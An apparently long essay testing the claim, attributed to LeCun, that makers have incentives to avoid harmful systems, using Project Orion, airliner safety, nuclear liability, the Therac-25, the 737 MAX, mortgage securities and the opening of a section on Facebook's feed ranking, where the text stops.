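Project Orion was a design for a spaceship that would throw nuclear bombs out behind it and ride the blasts on shock absorbers. Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer, led the work at General Atomic in San Diego from 1958. Nuclear explosions would give a much faster exhaust than a chemical rocket's, which reaches about 4 kilometres per second. A rocket's starting weight roughly triples each time a mission needs extra speed equal to its exhaust speed, so a mission needing 16 kilometres per second would multiply a chemical rocket's weight by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. The Orion team designed ships to take eight people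 and 100 tons of cargo to Mars and back.

Project Orion ended in January 1965. In *Death of a Project* (1965), the physicist Freeman Dyson held four groups responsible: the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the supporters of a nuclear test ban, and scientists who took no interest in propulsion. Dyson had worked on Orion and was sorry that it ended, but he thought all four groups had acted from good motives.

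Orion was short of money throughout. By 1960 its only willing sponsor was the Air Force, which could legally pay only for military projects. Each year Air Force officials had to invent military uses for a spaceship, and the Defense Department found those uses spurious or undesirable and refused to let the project grow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 then prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so Orion could not legally fly. In 1964 the Air Force said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution, and NASA declined. The whole project had cost $10 million, about a hundredth of what the government had spent on the nuclear aircraft.

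Dyson wrote in 1965 that any responsible official who thought about Orion would picture a shipload of bombs "wiping out half of Florida". He believed engineers could easily make such an accident impossible, but could not remove the fear of it. Later he gave more weight to fallout. In a 1998 recording, Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he recalled working out how many people the fallout would kill. The team judged the number acceptable and small compared with deaths from coal mining or traffic. Dyson came to doubt that the public would agree. While working at the US disarmament agency in 1962 and 1963, he decided that a test ban mattered more than Orion, mainly because the number of weapons tests was doubling every three years.

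LeCun is therefore right that fear of radiation helped to end Orion, and his point about nuclear weapons has some merit. But the treaty's supporters were trying to stop weapons tests, and most of them had never heard of Orion. The people building Orion had estimated how many deaths it would cause and still wanted to continue. "We just stop" describes what happened only if "we" means the government that was funding the project. The government also gave up little by stopping, since it had no pressing need to send eight people to Mars.

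### How airliners became safe

The Comet, made by the British company de Havilland, entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets while engineers modified everything they thought might have been responsible. Flights resumed ten weeks later with the government's approval, although nobody had established the cause. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

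De Havilland had good reason to think the Comet was safe. An airliner's cabin stretches slightly each time the crew pressurises it, and repeated stretching can crack the metal. The company had put a section of cabin through about 18,000 of these cycles before it failed, whereas the two planes that crashed had made roughly 1,290 and 900 flights. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland's test section had lasted much longer because engineers had earlier subjected it to unusually high pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to cracking.

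Few companies have had a stronger interest in getting safety right than de Havilland, which was years ahead of its rivals and lost that lead because of the Comet crashes. The redesigned Comet did not carry passengers until October 1958, the month Boeing's 707 entered service. Despite its interest in safety, the company had not realized that the test was misleading. Government investigators discovered this, and every manufacturer could use their findings.

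Certification and accident investigation have made that kind of learning routine. A government authority must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, though certification can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. An international convention also requires governments to investigate accidents and report on them. In the United States, this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not certify aircraft and so has no approvals of its own to defend. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the improvement in air safety partly to the lessons the board draws from each crash.

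The improvement has been enormous. Boeing's data, as Flight Safety Foundation reports, show more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures of commercial jets in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. For later decades, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of death each time a passenger boards a plane, which MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* sets out:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding, worldwide |
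|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The fatal accident rate of American airlines also fell, from 15 per billion miles flown in 1960 to about 0.3 in 1999, as calculated from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. Worldwide, the airline trade body IATA (2026) counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The year 2025 was worse than average, with eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, 241 of them on one Air India flight.

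Passengers deserve some of the credit. Issues in Science and Technology argues that there would be no airline industry if jets were anywhere near as deadly as cars, which seems right. But passengers have put up with far more danger than they face today. International figures in The Press' *The Fatality Rate* (1960) show that deaths per passenger-mile fell by only about a third between 1952 and 1959, and imply that the distance people flew more than doubled. The 1959 rate was more than a hundred times the 2004 rate given in Scoop's *Air Passenger Deaths Lowest In 60 Years* (2005), though 2004 was an unusually safe year. Passengers may refuse to fly if flying seems dangerous, but they can't inspect a fuselage for cracks. Airlines are better-informed customers, and a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and damages their reputation.

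Lawsuits probably mattered less to airlines than one might expect. Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline normally owed no more than about $8,300 for a passenger's death on an international flight. After 1966, the limit on flights to and from the United States was still only $75,000. Insurers have more power over airlines than these limits suggest, because an airline can't operate without cover. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers gave a week's notice that they would withdraw most cover for damage on the ground caused by war or terrorism. Governments provided the cover instead, and airlines continued to operate.

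The best evidence that regulation works is the difference between countries. Airlines around the world buy from much the same manufacturers, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. Regulation can't explain the whole gap, since poorer airports, older aircraft and less training presumably contribute. The industry also regulates itself. IATA reports 0.98 accidents per million flights for airlines on the register of its own safety audit and 2.55 for the rest, though the audited airlines probably had other advantages. Airbus's *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the improvement in safety to new technology. Barnett also mentions technology, along with training and the American safety agencies, but his study measured the trend without testing explanations for it.

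LeCun's account of jets is therefore about right, provided that "engineering" includes the work of investigators and inspectors. Makers and airlines wanted safe planes, and they learned to produce them over decades of crashes, none of which was large enough to end the industry. That learning still depends on legal duties that governments often neglect. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and 19% in Africa.

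### Why nuclear power needed a liability cap

General Electric (GE), which was developing a reactor for the nuclear aircraft, wanted the government to cover any claims against it if a reactor fell on an inhabited area. The AEC's negotiators answered that GE's contract did not include flight tests and that such an accident was extremely unlikely. By December 1952 GE's staff were trained to begin a crucial set of experiments, but the company refused to accept the nuclear material for them until it had unlimited protection. President Eisenhower approved the protection in July 1954, except in cases of bad faith or wilful misconduct. According to GAO, the dispute delayed the experiments by about 18 months.

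The same problem soon arose with power stations, which a 1954 law allowed private companies to own. In March 1957 an AEC study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, though it described such an accident as very improbable. American insurers pooled their resources to offer $60 million of cover per plant, an unusually large sum for a single industrial risk at the time. Executives from GE and Westinghouse, the main reactor builders, told Congress that they could not continue without protection against claims above that amount.

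Congress capped their liability in the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. The Act required the owners of large reactors to buy all the insurance they could get. The government promised up to $500 million on top of that, and the Act barred claims above the combined total of $560 million. If the $7 billion accident had happened, victims could have recovered at most 8% of their losses, and private insurers would have paid less than 1%.

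GE and Westinghouse were more cautious than the inequality for a self-interested firm would predict. Even if the chance of the $7 billion accident had been one in 100,000 each year, the expected damage would have been only $70,000 a year, which is trivial beside the cost of a power station. They held back because a single accident could have bankrupted them. This supports the no-incentive argument, since private firms refused to build reactors that might do terrible harm, even though they thought the harm very unlikely. The government wanted the reactors anyway, so it removed the firms' reason for refusing.

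Supporters of the Act reply that it also helped potential victims, because it guaranteed a fund that a bankrupt electricity company could not have provided. They can add that the government licensed and inspected the plants. Both points are fair, although until 1975 the AEC was responsible for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. The Act did affect construction. When the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, it accepted a lower court's finding that the plants in that case would probably not have been completed without the Act.

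Congress intended the Act to last ten years, but in 2024 extended it to 2065. The fund is now about $16 billion and comes from reactor owners, who must all contribute after a serious accident at any plant. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve. The operators misread what was happening, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and researchers have found no clear effect on public health. But the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Insurers paid roughly $71 million for public claims and legal costs, so the liability cap never applied. Within a year the electricity companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

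Orders for new reactors in the United States had nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people blame for the end of reactor building there. Electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and interest rates and construction costs had risen. The accident made matters worse, because regulators paused new licences, demanded expensive changes to plants and began to require evacuation plans. On Long Island, the local county refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the newly built Shoreham plant. The plant's owner had spent more than $5 billion on it, but agreed in 1989 to close it without ever running it commercially.

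At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the state designed, ran and regulated the reactor, and would bear the cost of an accident. In principle, this should have made the state very careful. In 1983 Soviet engineers had found at another plant that lowering the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. They did not correct the fault in time or properly warn the operators. The explosion on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, caused thousands of thyroid cancers and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet authorities restarted the site's other three reactors by the end of 1987, and the last of them ran until December 2000.

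Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, but France, Japan and South Korea kept building them. In the United States, coal supplied much of the electricity that the cancelled reactors would have produced. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. Fear therefore restrained nuclear power, whose accidents were sudden and easy to trace, much more than it restrained coal, which did more harm.

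### When danger was enough

Danger restrained builders most effectively when one accident could ruin whoever was responsible and somebody else had to agree before the work could continue. GE needed insurers or the government to take on its risk, Orion needed a sponsor, and an airliner needs a certificate. No single day's exhaust fumes could bankrupt the makers of leaded petrol, and they needed nobody's agreement after the government's committee cleared the fuel in 1926.

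Danger was also more likely to stop a project when the people who could reject it had an alternative. Kennedy had missiles, NASA had chemical rockets and the electricity companies had coal. Danger deterred governments much less when they badly wanted the technology. The American government took over the nuclear industry's risk, and the Soviet government kept running the other reactors at Chernobyl after one exploded.

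Fear of ruin has another weakness as a restraint. An accident that would cost ten times what a company owns frightens its shareholders no more than one that would cost exactly what it owns, because either would bankrupt the company. The company therefore has no more reason to prevent the larger accident, even though it would do more harm.

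## Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX: accidents that also hurt their makers

The no-incentive argument assumes that a harmful system is bad for its maker. This was true of the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in five months. The Therac-25's maker faced lawsuits and a recall, and Boeing lost nearly $19 billion. Yet both products stayed in use after their first accidents and went on to harm more people.

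The Therac-25's maker thought an overdose was impossible, so it kept looking for other explanations. At Boeing, some staff noticed the weaknesses that later contributed to the crashes, but their warnings did not change the design.

### How the Therac-25 gave overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, brought out the Therac-25 in late 1982 and installed eleven in Canada and the United States. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times as strong, which the machine fired at a target. A filter then absorbed much of the output and evened out the rest. A turntable moved the target and filter into place for X-rays and out of the way for electrons. The main danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

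Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, used lawsuits and regulators' records to reconstruct how this happened. In two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the sequence was as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, and the software began setting up the strong beam. Adjusting the magnets took about eight seconds.
2. During those seconds the operator moved the cursor back up and changed the "x" to "e" for electrons.
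3. The part of the program that controlled the turntable read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The part that controlled the beam had already finished reading the entry, so it kept the X-ray settings. Nothing in the software compared the two.
5. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.

The fault appeared only when operators typed quickly, so it became more likely as they gained experience. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

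AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error, but the error never hurt anyone because independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on when the settings were wrong. AECL left some of these hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. After the error killed two patients in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, worked out why his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, which triggered the same error.

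### Why AECL thought an overdose was impossible

AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. If that were right, an accident that did $1 trillion of damage would add only $10 to the expected cost. A company that believes such an estimate has no reason to spend money on interlocks, however much an accident would hurt it.

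The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A 61-year-old woman told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. She had received perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment, and eventually lost a breast and the use of an arm. The hospital's physicist asked AECL's engineers whether the machine could have failed to spread the beam, and they said it could not.

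After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL could not reproduce the problem. It suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. It later told American regulators that it could only suspect the accident's cause. A consultant, the Canadian radiation regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer all recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one.

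A hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a third injury in January 1986. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although AECL knew about the Hamilton injury, and the Marietta patient had already sued. It gave the Tyler centre much the same answer in March, after the first patient there felt a shock and a burning pain in his back. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the machine gave a second patient an overdose to the face, and he died within three weeks. The first Tyler patient died that summer.

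Fritz Hager, the Tyler centre's physicist, then practised with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce it, and succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

Patients injured by the Therac-25 felt the harm immediately, yet nobody established the cause for ten months. Hospitals had no legal duty to report injuries, and other users of the machine did not know about the early cases. Operators were also used to error messages. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

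AECL had little to gain from leaving the fault in place, except to delay the cost of a redesign. Overconfidence explains its behaviour better than greed does, but the threat of lawsuits may have made matters worse. Leveson and Turner observe that fear of liability and lost business makes it hard to find out the details of serious engineering mistakes. If so, liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents but also a reason to keep quiet about them afterwards. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the evidence about AECL's own reasoning is thin.

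The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. AECL was still negotiating the repairs in January 1987 when the machine gave a sixth patient an overdose, again in Yakima. American and Canadian regulators then told hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. AECL issued the fifth and final revision of its repair plan that July. The repairs included hardware safeguards against software errors.

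### How the 737 MAX came to depend on one sensor

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its small airliner with new engines that would burn up to 15% less fuel. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that Boeing would probably respond with an entirely new aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

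*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of what followed. The staff drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and on interviews with managers and regulators.

The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was pointing steeply upwards. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Two sensors, one on each side of the aircraft, measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS would push the nose down in normal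 flight, and would do it again after the pilots had pulled the nose back up.

Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, without knowing that Boeing had just made the system more powerful.

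### What Boeing's staff knew

Boeing's employees raised or recorded several problems before the first crash:

| Date | What staff found or asked | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects a response within four seconds. | Recorded the result in at least six internal documents. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. |
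| December 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. | Kept the single sensor. |
| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. | A colleague replied that he did not think so. |
| August 2017 | An alert that should warn pilots when the two sensors disagree did not work on most of the aircraft. | Planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the first crash. |
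| June 2018 | A factory supervisor wrote that rushed production was endangering quality, and later suggested a pause. | Continued to increase production. |

Warnings look clearer after a crash than before it, and any large engineering project raises many concerns that never lead to an accident. The supervisor's complaint was about the factory, not MCAS. A single slow response in a simulator did not prove that the design was unsafe, but it was a good reason to run more tests. Boeing later told Congress that it had relied on industry-wide assumptions about pilots' reactions, but the simulator test had given it evidence that those assumptions might be wrong.

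Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee that he did not know at the time that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had responded so slowly. If that is right, the person who approved the design lacked information he needed, though others at Boeing had it. None of the engineers formally reported to him.

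The FAA was poorly placed to fill the gap because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the simulator test and did not report it. In a 2016 survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

### The company's interest and the manager's

Boeing rewarded staff for keeping to the schedule and avoiding simulator training. After the first flight in 2016, it gave Teal restricted stock options for keeping the programme on time. It also gave its technical pilots an award for their work on training that did not need a simulator. Their chief told a colleague in 2017 that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training.

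The first crash came more than two years after Teal's reward. By then, he and the programme's general manager had moved to other jobs at Boeing. Mortgage lenders created a similar problem in the 2000s by rewarding staff for loans that later went bad.

Rewards like these can lead a manager to take risks that the company should refuse. Suppose a manager would lose a $100,000 bonus by delaying an aircraft, and would lose $1 million in future earnings if it crashed because of the decision not to delay. A purely self-interested manager would delay only if the chance of a crash was above 10%. Boeing stood to save at most about $400 million on the Southwest clause and to lose $19 billion, so on those figures it should have refused any chance of a crash above about 2%. If the chance was 5%, a manager who neither wanted a crash nor thought one likely would still go ahead, even though the risk was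 too high for Boeing.

Shareholders have good reason to fix this by paying managers differently, as a defender of the no-incentive argument could point out. But they first have to find out that the rewards are dangerous, and they could not have learned that from Boeing's accounts while the aircraft were selling well.

### Between the two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same thing had begun to happen on the aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. That flight's captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

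Boeing and the FAA soon suspected MCAS and sent pilots instructions that did not at first name it. They left the MAX in service while Boeing worked on new software. In November a Boeing official told pilots at American Airlines that "the worst thing that can ever happen is a tragedy like this". There is no reason to think he was insincere. Boeing had counted on pilots to step in if MCAS failed, but it had not told them it existed.

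In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It expected the repair by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes helps explain why waiting could have seemed reasonable. Spread evenly over the expected 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, that is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 387 had about a 2% chance of another crash in the seven months before the expected repair. Two per cent of $19 billion is roughly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX, so it made a profit of about $2 billion on the aircraft it delivered between the crashes, although a pause would only have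 delayed much of that profit.

The estimate was probably much too low. It assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly, and the FAA had apparently not heard about the test pilot who responded too slowly. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

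### What it cost to correct them

Defenders of the argument can best reply that both makers fixed their products. AECL added hardware safeguards. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. It also recommended simulator training for pilots. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Over several decades, such corrections have helped make flying extremely safe.

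This is a fair point, but the lessons came only after serious harm. The Therac-25 injured four more patients after AECL had investigated the Hamilton overdose and modified the machine. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people, 157 of them in the second crash, after the first had pointed to the cause. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost fifty times the most it could have owed Southwest under the training clause, and the MAX was still grounded.

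The legal costs have continued since then. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim of the Ethiopian crash (AFP, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*). Boeing accepted full responsibility for that crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A separate $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims amounts to about $1.3 million each (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

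Outsiders also did much of the correcting. A hospital physicist found the fault in the Therac-25, and regulators stopped its routine use. Foreign governments grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The makers might eventually have corrected the problems on their own, but both had already misread at least one serious accident.

Engineers elsewhere did not fully learn the lesson about interlocks. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 article looking back on the accidents, Leveson found that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. Boeing had another accident in January 2024, when a cabin panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in mid-air, a failure unrelated to MCAS. Shareholders sued, accusing the company of putting profit before safety. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming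 from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

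## Mortgage securities and social media since 2000: systems rewarded for the wrong measure

Boeing gave Michael Teal stock for keeping the 737 MAX on schedule, which had little to do with whether the aircraft was safe. American mortgage finance in the 2000s had similar rewards at every stage. Brokers, lenders, banks and rating agencies earned money by completing deals, whether or not the borrowers could repay, and the losses ruined several of the firms involved. Facebook likewise built software to show people the posts they were most likely to react to, which were often posts that made them angry.

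Both systems relied on a proxy measure. The number of loans sold stood in for sound lending, and comments and reactions stood in for whether people were glad to have seen a post. Both proxies also brought in revenue, so business looked good while the damage built up.

The harm is much better established for mortgage securities than for social media. The 2008 crisis clearly did enormous harm, though people still argue about what caused it. The best experiments on social media find small average effects on adults, and few good experiments have studied children.

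### From a borrower to an investor

In 2006 Citigroup bought 4,499 subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, from the Californian lender New Century and turned them into $947 million of bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to find out what caused the crisis, used this deal in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) to show how the business worked.

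The average loan was about $210,000. Typically a broker found the borrower, and New Century lent the money at a rate that was fixed for two years and could then rise sharply. Within months New Century sold the loan to Citigroup, which sold investors bonds backed by the pool of loans.

| Who | What they were paid for | What risk they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage broker | Each completed loan, often with a larger fee if the borrower accepted a higher interest rate | Almost none |
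| New Century | Selling loans to banks | Having to buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale |
| Citigroup | Turning loans into bonds and selling them | Part of the riskiest slice, and anything it could not sell |
| Moody's and S&P | Rating the bonds, for about $208,000 and $135,000 | Their reputations |
| Investors | Lending the money, in return for interest | Losses on the loans |

Citigroup divided the pool into slices, and losses fell on the lowest slices first. The top 78% received a triple-A rating, the highest available. Investors in those slices would lose nothing until the pool had lost 22% of its value. Even if half the borrowers defaulted and selling their homes recovered only 60% of what they owed, the pool would lose just 20%.

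The lower slices were harder to sell, so banks gathered them from many pools into new securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and divided those into slices too. The rating agencies gave triple-A ratings to about 80% of a typical CDO, although it was made mostly of low-rated slices from the original pools.

The ratings depended on how likely the agencies assumed the pools were to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 low-rated slices, each with a 10% chance of being wiped out, and its top slice is safe unless more than 30 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that the top slice loses money is less than one in 100 million. If the slices all fail together, because a nationwide fall in house prices wipes them all out, the chance is 10%. The agencies didn't assume complete independence, but they badly underestimated how far prices could fall across the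 whole country.

Banks issued nearly $700 billion of these CDOs between 2003 and 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the CDO "the engine that powered the mortgage supply chain". CDO buyers took the slices that nobody else wanted, which kept up demand for new loans.

### Why banks built towards their own losses

Many of the people involved believed the securities were safe. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases of 400 managers in mortgage securitisation. If they had seen the crash coming, they should have sold their houses or at least avoided buying bigger ones. They did no better than lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and many bought second homes or larger ones near the peak. Citigroup kept about $43 billion of the supposedly safest CDO slices. Its chief executive, Charles Prince, recalled a senior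 colleague telling him in September 2007 that the bank was "never going to lose a penny" on them. Two months later, the bank announced losses of $8–11 billion on its subprime holdings.

Others in the business knew more. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that New Century's internal auditors repeatedly criticised its lending, and that the head of its lending subsidiary responded by cutting their budget and complaining that they were "out of control". The examiner who investigated the company's bankruptcy said it had a "brazen obsession" with making more loans. At Citigroup, an underwriter named Richard Bowen found in 2006 that about 60% of the mortgages his division was buying did not meet the bank's own standards. As at Boeing, the people who warned of problems did not have the power to stop the product.

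Pay gave top executives little reason to look harder. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculates that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both banks collapsed in 2008. But pay can't explain everything, because the same executives lost most of the value of the large shareholdings they still had. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) finds that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. Mistaken beliefs at the top probably mattered more than cynicism, but bonuses made it easier for executives to keep those beliefs.

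The rating agencies might have corrected the mistake. Until 1929 investors had paid for ratings by subscription, but by the 2000s the bank selling a bond paid for its rating and could take its business to another agency. Three firms issued about 98% of all ratings, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a US Senate investigation. Analysts at Moody's and S&P knew that lending standards were getting worse, but the report points out that accurate ratings would have discouraged buyers and cut the agencies' profits. In 2006 Moody's gave triple-A ratings to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

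Regulation also increased demand for top-rated mortgage securities. A bank that held ordinary mortgages had to fund about 4% of their value with its shareholders' money, but a rule adopted in the early 2000s cut this to 1.6% for mortgage securities with top ratings. Banks could therefore reduce the capital they needed by swapping loans for top-rated bonds backed by similar loans. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes the economist Arnold Kling, who thought the rule also encouraged the rating agencies to be too optimistic.

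Firms were reluctant to stop alone while their rivals were making money. In July 2007 Prince told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing", a bank had to get up and dance. He was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, but the remark applies equally well to mortgages. The insurer AIG, which had promised to cover losses on CDOs, decided early in 2006 to stop covering new ones. Banks still issued a record quantity of CDOs that year without it.

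Most of the damage fell on people outside the banks. American households lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth, and about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the commission reported. When the job market was at its worst, some 26 million Americans were unemployed, had given up looking or could not find full-time work. Citigroup's shares were worth about $270 billion at the end of 2006, or about 2.5% of what households lost. Its shareholders could lose no more than that, so the bank's own wealth capped its liability. The government put $45 billion into Citigroup to keep it going.

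The business ended when investors stopped buying. New Century went bankrupt in April 2007, and the market for new subprime securities had largely closed by the end of that year. This was the kind of market discipline LeCun describes, but it came after lenders had made millions of bad loans. In 2010 Congress tried to strengthen lenders' incentives by requiring securitisers to keep at least 5% of the risk on all but the safest mortgages.

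### The dissenting accounts of the crisis

HousingWire notes that only the commission's six Democrats endorsed its main report. Three of the four Republicans wrote a joint dissent that put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble. They pointed out that house prices had also soared in countries with different financial rules, such as Spain and Britain, so American regulation and American bankers' greed could not be the only causes. This is a strong objection to any account that blames the mortgage chain alone.

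The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, blamed government policies that promoted home ownership among people with low incomes. He argued that these policies had pushed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, into risky loans. The majority thought the two companies had contributed but "ultimately followed rather than led Wall Street", according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. The default figures support the majority's view. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2% of those with loans held or guaranteed by Fannie and Freddie were seriously behind on payments by the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those whose loans had gone into private securities.

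If Wallison were right, the crisis would be a weaker argument against free markets. It would still count against the no-incentive argument, because private lenders and banks competed to make loans that would ruin them, even though they were free to turn those loans down.

### How a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement

When someone opens Facebook, there are usually far more posts available than they will read. The company's software collects these posts and predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each one. The predictions come from a machine-learning model fitted to records of what users did with earlier posts. The software then combines the predictions into a single score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

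Facebook's managers chose the weights in that score. Under the system introduced in 2018, a like was worth one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face five, and a "significant" comment 30, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. Leaving out the other actions, and some adjustments for how close the two users were, the formula was roughly

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(significant comment),

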